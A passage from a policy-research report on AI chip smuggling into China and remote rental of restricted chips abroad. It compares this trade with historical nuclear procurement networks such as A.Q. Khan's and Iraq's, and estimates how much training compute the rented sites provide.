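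The CNAS model may also have underestimated the largest schemes. It included a route in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia order tens of thousands of chips and pass on a large share of them, but it assigned only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. The alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed schemes both resemble this route. If the allegations are true, such orders carried more computing power than all the small dealers in Epoch AI's list of cases combined.

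### Evidence since April 2026

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on indictments or dealers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. The gap could have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a Malaysian server sold through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Still, a gap this large on one route fits a total of hundreds of thousands of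 smuggled chips better than one of tens of thousands.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a newer allegation, reported by The Information, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Epoch AI's whole list has only 157,000. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's purchases. If the allegation is true, it is the sort of discovery to expect when the detection rate is low. But adding the 240,000 to the list and multiplying by four again would be a mistake, because the detection rate rises as more of the smuggling comes to light.

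Other news suggests the total could be lower. Nvidia now says that after visiting more warehouses it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Removing Megaspeed from the simple calculation with a 25% detection rate would lower the total by nearly 180,000 H100-equivalents. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found at the additional sites. It told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

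Grunewald expected far less new smuggling in 2026, only about 20,000 B300-equivalents. If a B300 counts for about as much as a B200, that is around 50,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for 2025. The estimate is so far below the 660,000 partly because it covers a single year, while the 660,000 covers everything up to the end of 2025. There was also reason to expect a fall, since Epoch AI mentions that the United States had loosened its controls on paper and that the authorities had disrupted several major smuggling operations.

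For a forecast this low to be right, licensed H200s would probably also have to meet much of the demand, and so far they have not. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. With so few legal chips arriving, buyers still had a strong reason to turn to smugglers, and the new license requirements for Malaysia and Singapore came too late to affect most of the year. The forecast may well prove too low. Whether or not it does, Grunewald's November assessment is that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's total AI computing power.

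### Nvidia's view of the scale

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips have been smuggled into China. These would make up about a third of the computing power there, which is the comparison that matters for the export controls. They would be a much smaller share of Nvidia's business. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one outside China through October 2025, figures that Epoch AI uses to check its sales model. The smuggled chips would equal about 7% of those 7 million, so Nvidia is not far off, as far as its own business is concerned, in describing smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

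Huang also insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Testifying before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, he told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China this way. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said that the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating.

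The testimony makes it very hard to argue that smuggling is a myth. But it does little to narrow the range of estimates, since Huang's statement would be true whether the total was 290,000 H100-equivalents or 1.6 million.

### Where the chips are and who controls them

Even an exact national total would not show how much computing power a Chinese laboratory could put into one training run. The estimates count chips that arrived, some of which have probably failed since. ChinaTalk makes no deduction for burned-out chips, and notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips. The totals also exclude chips rented abroad. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) thinks these could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power.

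*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The comparison is useful for scale, but a supercomputer has one operator, while the smuggled chips went to an unknown number of buyers. Dealers have described orders of 200 or 300 chips as well as orders of several thousand. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips would amount to more than 1,500 lots of 300, or fewer than 100 lots of 5,000. A laboratory would find it much easier to gather the chips if they had been sold in the larger lots.

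The buyer of smuggled chips may not be their user. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a laboratory can use smuggled chips it never bought, and scattered ownership may be less of an obstacle to assembling training compute than the list of buyers suggests.

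## What nuclear procurement networks show about buying through front companies

Governments were buying controlled nuclear equipment through front companies long before anyone smuggled an AI chip, and international inspectors later reconstructed several of these efforts in detail. Fist and Grunewald made an early comparison with chips in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). They expected chip smuggling to become more organized as AI became a higher priority for the Chinese state. As "a direct analogy", they noted that Iran and North Korea had built their nuclear programs by smuggling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

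Most of the equipment was for enriching uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon needs a far higher share. A gas centrifuge raises the share slightly by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, so engineers pipe hundreds or thousands of centrifuges together into a cascade.

### Pakistan's purchases and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left his job at an enrichment plant in the Netherlands in about 1975. He took with him "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant", according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007). Pakistan therefore knew what to buy and who sold it. Its agents approached European manufacturers directly as well as through middlemen, and often paid up to 50% above the market price, according to *Understanding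 Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007). That paper summarizes *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Smuggled chips in China carry a similar or somewhat larger premium.

Much of what Pakistan bought was legal to sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, had a "trigger list" of equipment made specifically for nuclear use, but the list left out the general industrial goods a centrifuge plant also needs. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), British customs officials noticed a suspicious pattern of purchases in 1978, which led to the discovery that Pakistan was seeking enrichment technology. Britain acted too late to stop one important purchase, and Pakistan soon learned to copy the equipment. US intelligence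 had concentrated on plutonium, the other route to a bomb, and by some accounts analysts had dismissed Pakistan's ability to enrich uranium at all.

From November 1978 the United States sent about 300 diplomatic messages asking other governments to block sales to Pakistan's nuclear program. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* reports that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which helped prepare the messages, credited the resulting controls with a two-year delay. The agency was judging its own work and may have overstated the effect, but a delay is plausible because Pakistan had to make whatever it couldn't buy, and its engineering was weak. The campaign also depended on governments with other interests. West German officials were confident in their controls although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there,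 and the United States eased its own pressure when it wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Pakistan still got its enrichment plant, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. Fitzpatrick counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did business with him, and some supplied Iraq as well. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and North Korea probably received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London.

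Libya was by far the largest customer of Khan's network. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces the dealings from a first meeting with Khan in January 1984 to the end of 2003. Libya turned down the first offer as too demanding for its industry. Around 1990 it paid for centrifuge information but felt it had not received its money's worth. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. After September 2000 it ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, and later raised the order to 10,000. The network acted as the intermediary and passed the manufacturing to companies and workshops in other countries. The IAEA lists entities in 13 countries, including Malaysia, Switzerland, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

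On October 4, 2003, the German-flagged ship *BBC China* made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya. US and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of five containers and unloaded them. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory. The Mail & Guardian (2004), citing an inspectors' document, reported that the authorities missed another container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had publicly renounced its weapons program by then.

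The *BBC China* is the standard example of a successful seizure. RUSI explains that Western intelligence agencies already had informants inside Khan's network, so cargo inspection did not uncover it. The seizure gave the agencies proof they could use without exposing those informants. Even with informants, the seizure came nearly two decades after Khan first met the Libyans.

### Iraq before 1991

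*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq pursued at least five ways of enriching uranium in the 1980s, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Iraq's first choice was an old method that uses large magnets, partly because the main equipment was not on international control lists. Chinese companies made a similar choice when they bought chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under US export-control thresholds.

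Iraq turned to centrifuges in 1987 and needed much more foreign help with them. That year an Iraqi trading company bought half of H+H Metalform, a German maker of machine tools. H+H sold Iraq its own machines and acted as Iraq's purchasing agent, but it helped most by introducing Iraqi officials to German centrifuge experts, according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, an exportcontrols.info case study based on trial records and interviews. Iraq also had front companies across Europe. One in Britain spent about £1.25 million on 75 items for the enrichment program, according to another case study on the same site.

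Iraq bought just as widely for its other weapons. The UN inspectors' report *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (UNMOVIC, 2005) counts more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches involved in its chemical, biological and missile programs. When exporting countries began requiring licenses for the relevant goods in the mid-1980s, Iraq turned to countries without such rules and to longer chains of brokers, which cost it more. The controls still left the chemical program short of ingredients and kept the biological program from buying equipment for a dedicated factory, so it took equipment from civilian sites instead.

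Before the 1991 Gulf War, the press had speculated about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but "no hard information was available", as the IAEA later put it. Inspectors found the main centrifuge site only after the war, and they understood its full importance only in 1995, when the official who had run the program defected. Albright judges that Iraq was still a few years from a working centrifuge plant when the war stopped the program.

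Iraq's case is a reason to take low estimates of detection rates seriously. Hundreds of suppliers had seen some part of its purchasing, yet outsiders learned the extent only because Iraq had to admit inspectors after its defeat. Given this history, Epoch AI's assumption that investigators have found about a quarter of chip smuggling does not look especially pessimistic. But reporters and prosecutors probably watch the AI chip trade more closely than anyone watched machine tool sales in the 1980s.

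### Iran's front companies

Khan's network offered Iran centrifuge technology in 1987. On March 5 that year, Iran's prime minister endorsed a confidential proposal connected with the offer, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Iran then built its own purchasing channels, many of them through Dubai. An Iranian official quoted by Fitzpatrick was confident that sanctions would not stop the program because "you can get anything you need from Dubai".

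An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, about fifteen years after Khan's network made its offer, but the purchasing continued. Later efforts to stop it have relied largely on putting companies on sanctions lists, which works poorly when a company can trade under another name. *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases* lists eight aliases that LIMMT, a sanctioned supplier, had used to get around the restrictions. The U.S. Treasury also sanctioned a Chinese individual and six Iranian entities linked to missile procurement.

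RUSI reports that by 2023 Iran had developed at least ten models of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium. How much of this it owed to Khan is still in dispute. Some researchers doubt that a determined state needs a supplier like him, now that more of the technical information is public and more companies make the dual-use goods. Libya tried to buy a finished plant, while Iran used foreign goods to build an industry that could eventually make its own machines, and this difference matters for chips.

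### Suppliers, volumes, lists and penalties

Far fewer companies make leading AI chips than could make parts for a centrifuge. Almost all the chips in the known smuggling cases are Nvidia's, and a fairly small group of manufacturers builds them into servers. CNAS therefore recommended concentrating on the point of sale. Chip buyers are also less able to replace a lost supplier. Pakistan could copy industrial equipment from a sample, but a laboratory cannot copy an H100 that way, and China's own chips have been a weaker substitute. Having few suppliers makes chips easier to control, but this advantage fades after the first sale because any reseller with a warehouse can then become a supplier.

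Chip smugglers benefit from the large lawful trade in the same goods. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to buy a complete centrifuge, and even general industrial goods can look odd in combination, as they did to British customs officials. But a company that orders 1,000 Nvidia servers looks like any other cloud company, so detecting smuggling depends on finding out who the buyer is.

An early forecast underestimated how many chips smugglers could obtain through front companies. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) gave a central estimate of 5,500 chips for 2025, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000, if smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. Epoch AI's later median estimate for that year was 280,000, above the top of that range. Grunewald and Aird also thought that a few real cloud companies acting as fronts could obtain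 about 14,000 chips a year, compared with 1,500 for a large number of small shell companies. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations are true, they were right about which method is more productive.

A large trade does have one advantage for inspectors, which is that they can sample it. Suppose a government keeps a register of *S* exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted *N*. One random inspection misses the diverted chips with probability 1 − *N/S*, and *n* inspections all miss them with roughly that probability raised to the power *n*. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one, inspectors need:

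n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS calculates that if 10,000 of a million chips were smuggled, inspecting 229 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If the smuggled share were 7%, roughly what Epoch AI's estimate implies, a little over 30 inspections would be enough. The hard part is compiling a register of where exported chips are supposed to be, since BIS had no reliable record of this when CNAS proposed the scheme. Inspectors could not have sampled centrifuge parts this way, because nobody could have registered every motor and length of tubing that might end up in an enrichment plant.

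Gaps in control lists are a smaller problem for chips than they were for nuclear goods. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments complied with the controls in force at the time, according to Fitzpatrick. He could say this partly because the lists left out so many useful goods. The H100 is also dual-use, in the sense that most buyers want it for commercial work. But US rules define controlled chips by performance and clearly cover it, so disputes are about the buyer and the destination.

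Nuclear suppliers often received light penalties. By September 2007, only a few of the about 40 people publicly identified as working with Khan were in prison. A German court convicted senior H+H officials in 1994 for arms and missile exports, but prosecutors brought no further charges after they learned how much the company had done for the centrifuge program. The United States did not sanction many of Khan's associates until January 2009, almost five years after his televised confession. American prosecutors have moved faster on chips, winning some guilty pleas within a year or two of the shipments. In *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects this enforcement to continue even as Washington eases some restrictions.

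Controls on AI chips are weak because few countries treat the trade in smuggled chips as an offence. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction, although Fitzpatrick found that only a handful were enforcing theirs with thorough investigations and strict penalties. No such universal rule covers AI chips. Reselling a smuggled H100 is legal in China, and Singapore does not enforce American controls as such. No chip inspectorate can demand entry to a Chinese data center either, so outsiders may never get the kind of full account they eventually got from Libya.

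### What happens after delivery

The more important difference is that a buyer of centrifuges may be unable to use an incomplete delivery. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) called the procurement network "of decisive importance" to Libya's clandestine weapons program, yet the agency found no sign that Libya had produced enriched uranium. Libya had successfully tested a single centrifuge by October 2000 and then began to install three small cascades, the largest with 64 machines. It had completed none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Parts for the 10,000 advanced machines began to arrive in quantity in December 2002, but they did not include the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge is useless.

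This account relies partly on what Libya told inspectors. The IAEA checked the equipment and the payment and shipping documents, and judged Libya's statements about deliveries of the advanced model "consistent" with its findings, the stronger of its two grades.

A shortage of one part can prevent a buyer from completing most of its centrifuges. RUSI puts the Libyan order at about a million parts for 10,000 centrifuges, or about 100 per machine. If those 100 parts are all different and the authorities stop 9,000 of the 10,000 pieces of one kind, more than 99% of the parts arrive, but the buyer can complete only 1,000 centrifuges. If the authorities instead stopped 9,000 chips out of a million, the buyer would still have more than 99% of the computing power.

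Chips need servers, electricity and cooling, but smugglers usually deliver complete servers, and China can supply the rest. A hundred smuggled H100s fill about a dozen servers and can immediately run a finished model for customers or train a small one. Chinese buyers also need less outside expertise, because Chinese laboratories already train strong models. Iraq's centrifuge program depended heavily on a few German specialists, and Libya barely unpacked much of its equipment. Pakistan and Iran learned to use and copy what they bought, so they are better guides to China than Libya is, and neither precedent is encouraging for BIS.

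In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Lind and Mastanduno prefer CoCom as a precedent for the chip controls. CoCom was the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. They warn that a short list of controlled goods tends to grow, which makes enforcement harder and tempts supplier countries to defect. The Soviet Union got around CoCom through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries, and by their account, lack of access to key technologies was not why it fell behind. Mueller is skeptical of controlling AI computing at all, which leaves even less room for a nuclear model. Grunewald and Aird are more sympathetic to that model, and suggest that their proposals could become building blocks for "AI chip nonproliferation" aimed at rogue states and dangerous groups as well as China.

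CoCom seems the better guide to what chip controls can achieve, because the United States is trying to preserve a lead over a large rival, and each chip that gets through reduces that lead a little. The nuclear cases show more about how front companies operate and how long they last. Both precedents may overstate how well controls will work against China, because Libya had trouble for reasons that had little to do with access, and so did the Soviet Union, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

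### Whether pooling makes chips more like centrifuge parts

Scattered chips do resemble centrifuge parts in that they may have to be assembled before they can be used for a large training run. DeepSeek's V3 run of about 2.8 million chip-hours would take more than three years on 100 chips of the same kind, by which time the model would be badly out of date. On 2,000 chips it would take about two months. Twenty companies with 100 chips each have enough computing power between them, but none could finish the run alone in a useful time. If the chips have to be in one place, someone must buy them up and move them.

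Pooling would remove most of this step. The twenty companies could leave their chips where they are and train one model together, with whatever distance penalty the method carries. If the remaining sites could carry on after one was lost, the run would lose only about a twentieth of its computing power, whereas the loss of one kind of part was fatal for Libya's centrifuges. For the buyer, pooling therefore makes chips less like centrifuge parts, and it weakens the protection that nuclear controls gained from the need for assembly.

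Pooling makes the two cases more alike for enforcers, because small orders could matter for what they add up to. Without pooling, enforcers could reasonably ignore an order for 100 chips and look for buyers who were gathering thousands. British officials faced this problem in 1978, when they inferred from Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases that it was probably building an enrichment plant in secret. The odd mixture of goods helped them because it pointed to a single purpose. BIS would lack that clue if it saw twenty small orders for the same popular server.

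Pooling would also require people at every site to cooperate for months and agree on whose model they were training. Informants inside Khan's network did more to expose it than any customs inspection, and each additional participant is another possible informant. That risk is much smaller if one laboratory controls all the sites, or if the owners are in China and break no Chinese law by taking part.

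## Renting restricted chips in data centers abroad

A Chinese company can rent an advanced Nvidia chip in Malaysia or Thailand and use it remotely. Engineers in Beijing upload their data and code, start the job and download the result, while the chip stays in its owner's data center. Until November 2026 this was mostly legal, even for chips the company would have needed a license to buy.

### Why renting was mostly legal

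US export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. Once a Malaysian cloud company has lawfully installed a chip, renting it out doesn't move it. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing that providing computing capacity is not in itself an export.

Export rules restricted buying chips far more than renting them. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy a single H100, but it could rent thousands without one from another company in Malaysia, as long as that company was not a front.

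Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the business magazine *Caijing* on the rising risks of using Southeast Asian computing power, lists three situations in which a Chinese customer could still face American penalties:

- The customer is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies, or on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list, and rents controlled computing power without permission.
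- The customer uses a shell company to hide who controls it, or gives the provider false documents.
- Someone ships the chips onward to China.

The first of these is probably firmer for the Treasury's list than for BIS's Entity List, since the Entity List is also mainly about who may receive goods. The second covers the concealment that front companies rely on, and the third is ordinary smuggling. In May 2025 BIS also warned that providers might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a provider that rents out chips by the month may know very little about what its customers are training.

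Officials who wanted to stop the rentals were unsure that they could. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, notes that BIS built its powers around physical goods, so its authority over cloud contracts was unclear. The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the matter, passed the House in January 2026 but remained pending in the Senate. That same month, the government reopened a path for H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the two developments sent "mixed signals" about Washington's aims.

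### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The best-known allegation about rented chips concerns the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On July 17, 2026, it unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models on benchmarks. Five days later, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (Stan 2026, *White House*). He added that the purpose was likely to train AI models. The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that followed the H100's, and Chinese companies may not buy it without a license.

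Many later accounts go further than Kratsios's statement. He did not give a number of chips or say that Moonshot had trained K3 on the chips in Thailand. He mentioned K3 in a separate accusation, that Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's model Fable by training on its output. *Caijing* omitted his "likely" and reported that Moonshot was training its models on a GB300 cluster in Thailand.

Kratsios also made two claims about chips, and the law treats the two differently. Acquiring GB300 servers would have required a license, but using someone else's in Thailand generally would not. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, which carries a Reuters story, combines the claims and says Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. If Moonshot owned the servers in Thailand, that would be diversion rather than rental.

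Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded". The Next Web, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not specify whether it rented or bought them.

Two other accounts of K3's training don't depend on Thailand. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained the model on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Several sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied providing H200s and declined to say which chips were involved, but it did not deny the arrangement. The chips' location is also unclear. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and leased the capacity to customers in China, so a contract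 with Alibaba does not establish that the chips are in China.

The other account comes from The Information. Three people told the publication that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) adds that, according to the same report, Moonshot turned to two Chinese companies with Blackwells in their data centers, but neither had enough, so it had to connect eight-chip servers across data centers. According to Semafor's summary of the report, Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers.

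All three accounts could be true. Developers train a model in stages, and Moonshot could have done most of the training on Alibaba's cluster and used Blackwells for a later stage or for experiments. But none of the accounts shows that a cluster in Thailand produced K3, and the claim about Thailand has the least public detail.

### ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and INF Tech

In March 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly planning to use a cluster of 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia for AI research and development outside China. The cluster has 500 racks of 72 chips each and is worth around $2.5 billion. A company called Aolani Cloud formally owns and operates it. Nvidia said the plan was legal as long as the cluster itself complied with US export controls. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster would have some 90,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly a seventh of Epoch AI's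 median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, was the main user of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka, Japan, through a contract with an intermediary. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had previously worked in marketing data. Japan is a close American ally and Datasection needed no license to buy the chips, which shows how little the rules depended on who would use them.

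INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had a much smaller arrangement in Indonesia. According to a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 racks of Blackwell chips for about $100 million, with INF Tech lined up as the customer. At 72 chips per rack, that is 2,304 chips. The seller was Aivres, an American server maker part-owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Despite Inspur's stake and INF Tech's role, the *Journal*'s lawyers and experts found nothing plainly illegal in the deal.

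There is no comparable chip count for Alibaba, which rents capacity from Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, reports, based on Singapore filings, that Alibaba subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed.

The financing doesn't make Alibaba an owner, and money for one company linked to Megaspeed cannot explain how Megaspeed itself acquired billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The financing would matter more if Alibaba could also tell the nominal owner to sell or move the chips, but nobody has published evidence that it could.

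### Training abroad and serving users at home

*Caijing* reports that a common compromise among Chinese AI companies is to train models abroad, where they can rent the fastest chips, and run the finished models on weaker chips in China. People in the data center business call this "training outside, inference inside", inference being the use of a finished model to answer users.

The division suits the hardware because inference is easier to split up than training. One group of chips can serve one set of users without contacting any other group. Moonshot reportedly runs its models on H20s and recommends at least 64 of them for K3. A company can put one such group in Beijing and another in Shanghai without losing quality. It still needs many groups, and Moonshot ran short of chips soon after K3's release and put new subscribers on a waiting list.

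High prices at home are another reason to train abroad. The disputed filings put Moonshot's rental of 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, at $64.8 million, or about $2 million per server. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimate that this is roughly 350% above the going American rate. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. If the price is real, it suggests that restricted chips are very scarce in China.

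A company that trains abroad has to move its training data out of China and the finished model back in. Neither amount is especially large. The *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 carrying 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. Sending the same data over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take a little more than a week. At two bytes per parameter, a finished model the size of K3 takes up only 5.6 terabytes, which the same line could carry in about twelve hours.

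For a run at a single rented site, each transfer happens once. Ordinary training across two sites would need an exchange of about the same size at every step, so a connection that is adequate for training at one site abroad can be useless for training across two.

U.S. law did little to stop Chinese companies from bringing home models they had trained abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS chose not to enforce, would have controlled the export of some of the most powerful models. Companies such as Moonshot publish their models for anyone to download anyway. Chinese law limits training abroad more, because it restricts the transfer of personal data out of the country. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that companies therefore had to do some of the later training, on data from Chinese customers, inside China.

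### A growing market and the attempts to restrict it

Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, has had some of the fastest growth in data centers. Contracted capacity there rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research, a research firm cited by *Caijing*. That is enough for about thirty clusters like ByteDance's, which probably need 60 to 80 megawatts each, but Chinese companies have far less capacity there. The total includes unfinished sites, and American cloud companies and ordinary business customers also use much of the capacity.

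Spending figures can also mislead. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* cites a forecast of more than $10 billion in 2026 for computing services in Southeast Asia. It also reports that Thailand approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth $24.8 billion. That is ten times the value of the Malaysian cluster, but ByteDance needs a license to buy restricted chips for its own servers anywhere, so the sum is a poor guide to how many it can use in Thailand. Nvidia's billing figures don't show where its equipment ends up, either. Singapore customers make up about 22% of its billing, according to *Caijing*, but more than 99% of that equipment goes elsewhere.

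One person in the chip industry told Yicai that Southeast Asia could not use all its computing power without customers in China. Data center owners therefore have a strong reason to keep serving Chinese customers, but those who depend on Nvidia for their next shipment also have a reason not to upset Washington.

US officials began looking more closely at the rentals after K3. In July 2026 a BIS spokesperson confirmed a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips, The Information reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and sanctioning it, which would have brought the company under the first of *Caijing*'s exceptions. An administration official called the blacklist discussions preliminary.

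By August 7, BIS's enforcement arm was compiling one list of countries from which smugglers physically move chips to China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Stanciuc calls the second list unusual because remote use was not illegal. BIS could use it to see where a new rule would have the most effect, though the list could not support a prosecution by itself. Commerce had earlier shelved a draft rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

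Nvidia introduced a restriction of its own in the autumn. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners must have at least 51% non-Chinese customers. How much this limits a Chinese laboratory depends on what Nvidia counts. If the quota applies to the chips at each site, a laboratory could still rent 49% of a cluster the size of ByteDance's, or about 17,600 chips. If it applies to a partner's whole business, Chinese customers could rent an entire site as long as the partner had enough non-Chinese customers elsewhere. If it applies to the number of customers, it hardly limits the size of a rental.

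Chinese companies were already trying to reserve more capacity abroad. On November 12, Reuters reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve Nvidia chips overseas, while other companies had contacted data center operators and smaller AI laboratories were considering it. Three people familiar with the matter said the companies feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress. Moonshot looked at data centers in Europe, mainly for inference capacity, but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

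BIS, rather than Congress, imposed the restriction four days after the Reuters report. Yicai Global reports that Nvidia told partners it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the new license requirements. One company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients also had trouble extending its loans. A halt in shipments slows new construction but doesn't remove chips from sites that already have them, which is presumably why companies had wanted to sign contracts early.

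### Whether a rented site needs pooling

Most of the large rentals described here put thousands of chips in one place, on a fast network that the owner has already built. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of what such a site can do. Its developers pretrained a model, which is the first and usually the most communication-heavy stage of training, on 6,144 GB300s in 21.9 days. The chips sat in racks of 72, the same design as in ByteDance's cluster, and each chip had a connection of 400 gigabits per second to other racks. That comes to about 135,000 chip-days. The table shows how long the same amount of work would take at the sites above, if all Blackwell chips were equally fast and the larger clusters lost no efficiency:

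| Customer and site | Chips | Days for a run the size of Beam's |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 4 |
| Tencent, Osaka | 15,000 | 9 |
| Moonshot, from Alibaba (if H200s) | 20,000 | 17 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 58 |
| Moonshot, Qingyang (disputed) | 256 | 526 |

ByteDance and Tencent would have no need of pooling for a run of this size, and INF Tech could manage without it if it was willing to wait two months. Only the disputed rental in Qingyang is clearly too small. (It has 256 chips at the usual eight per server.)

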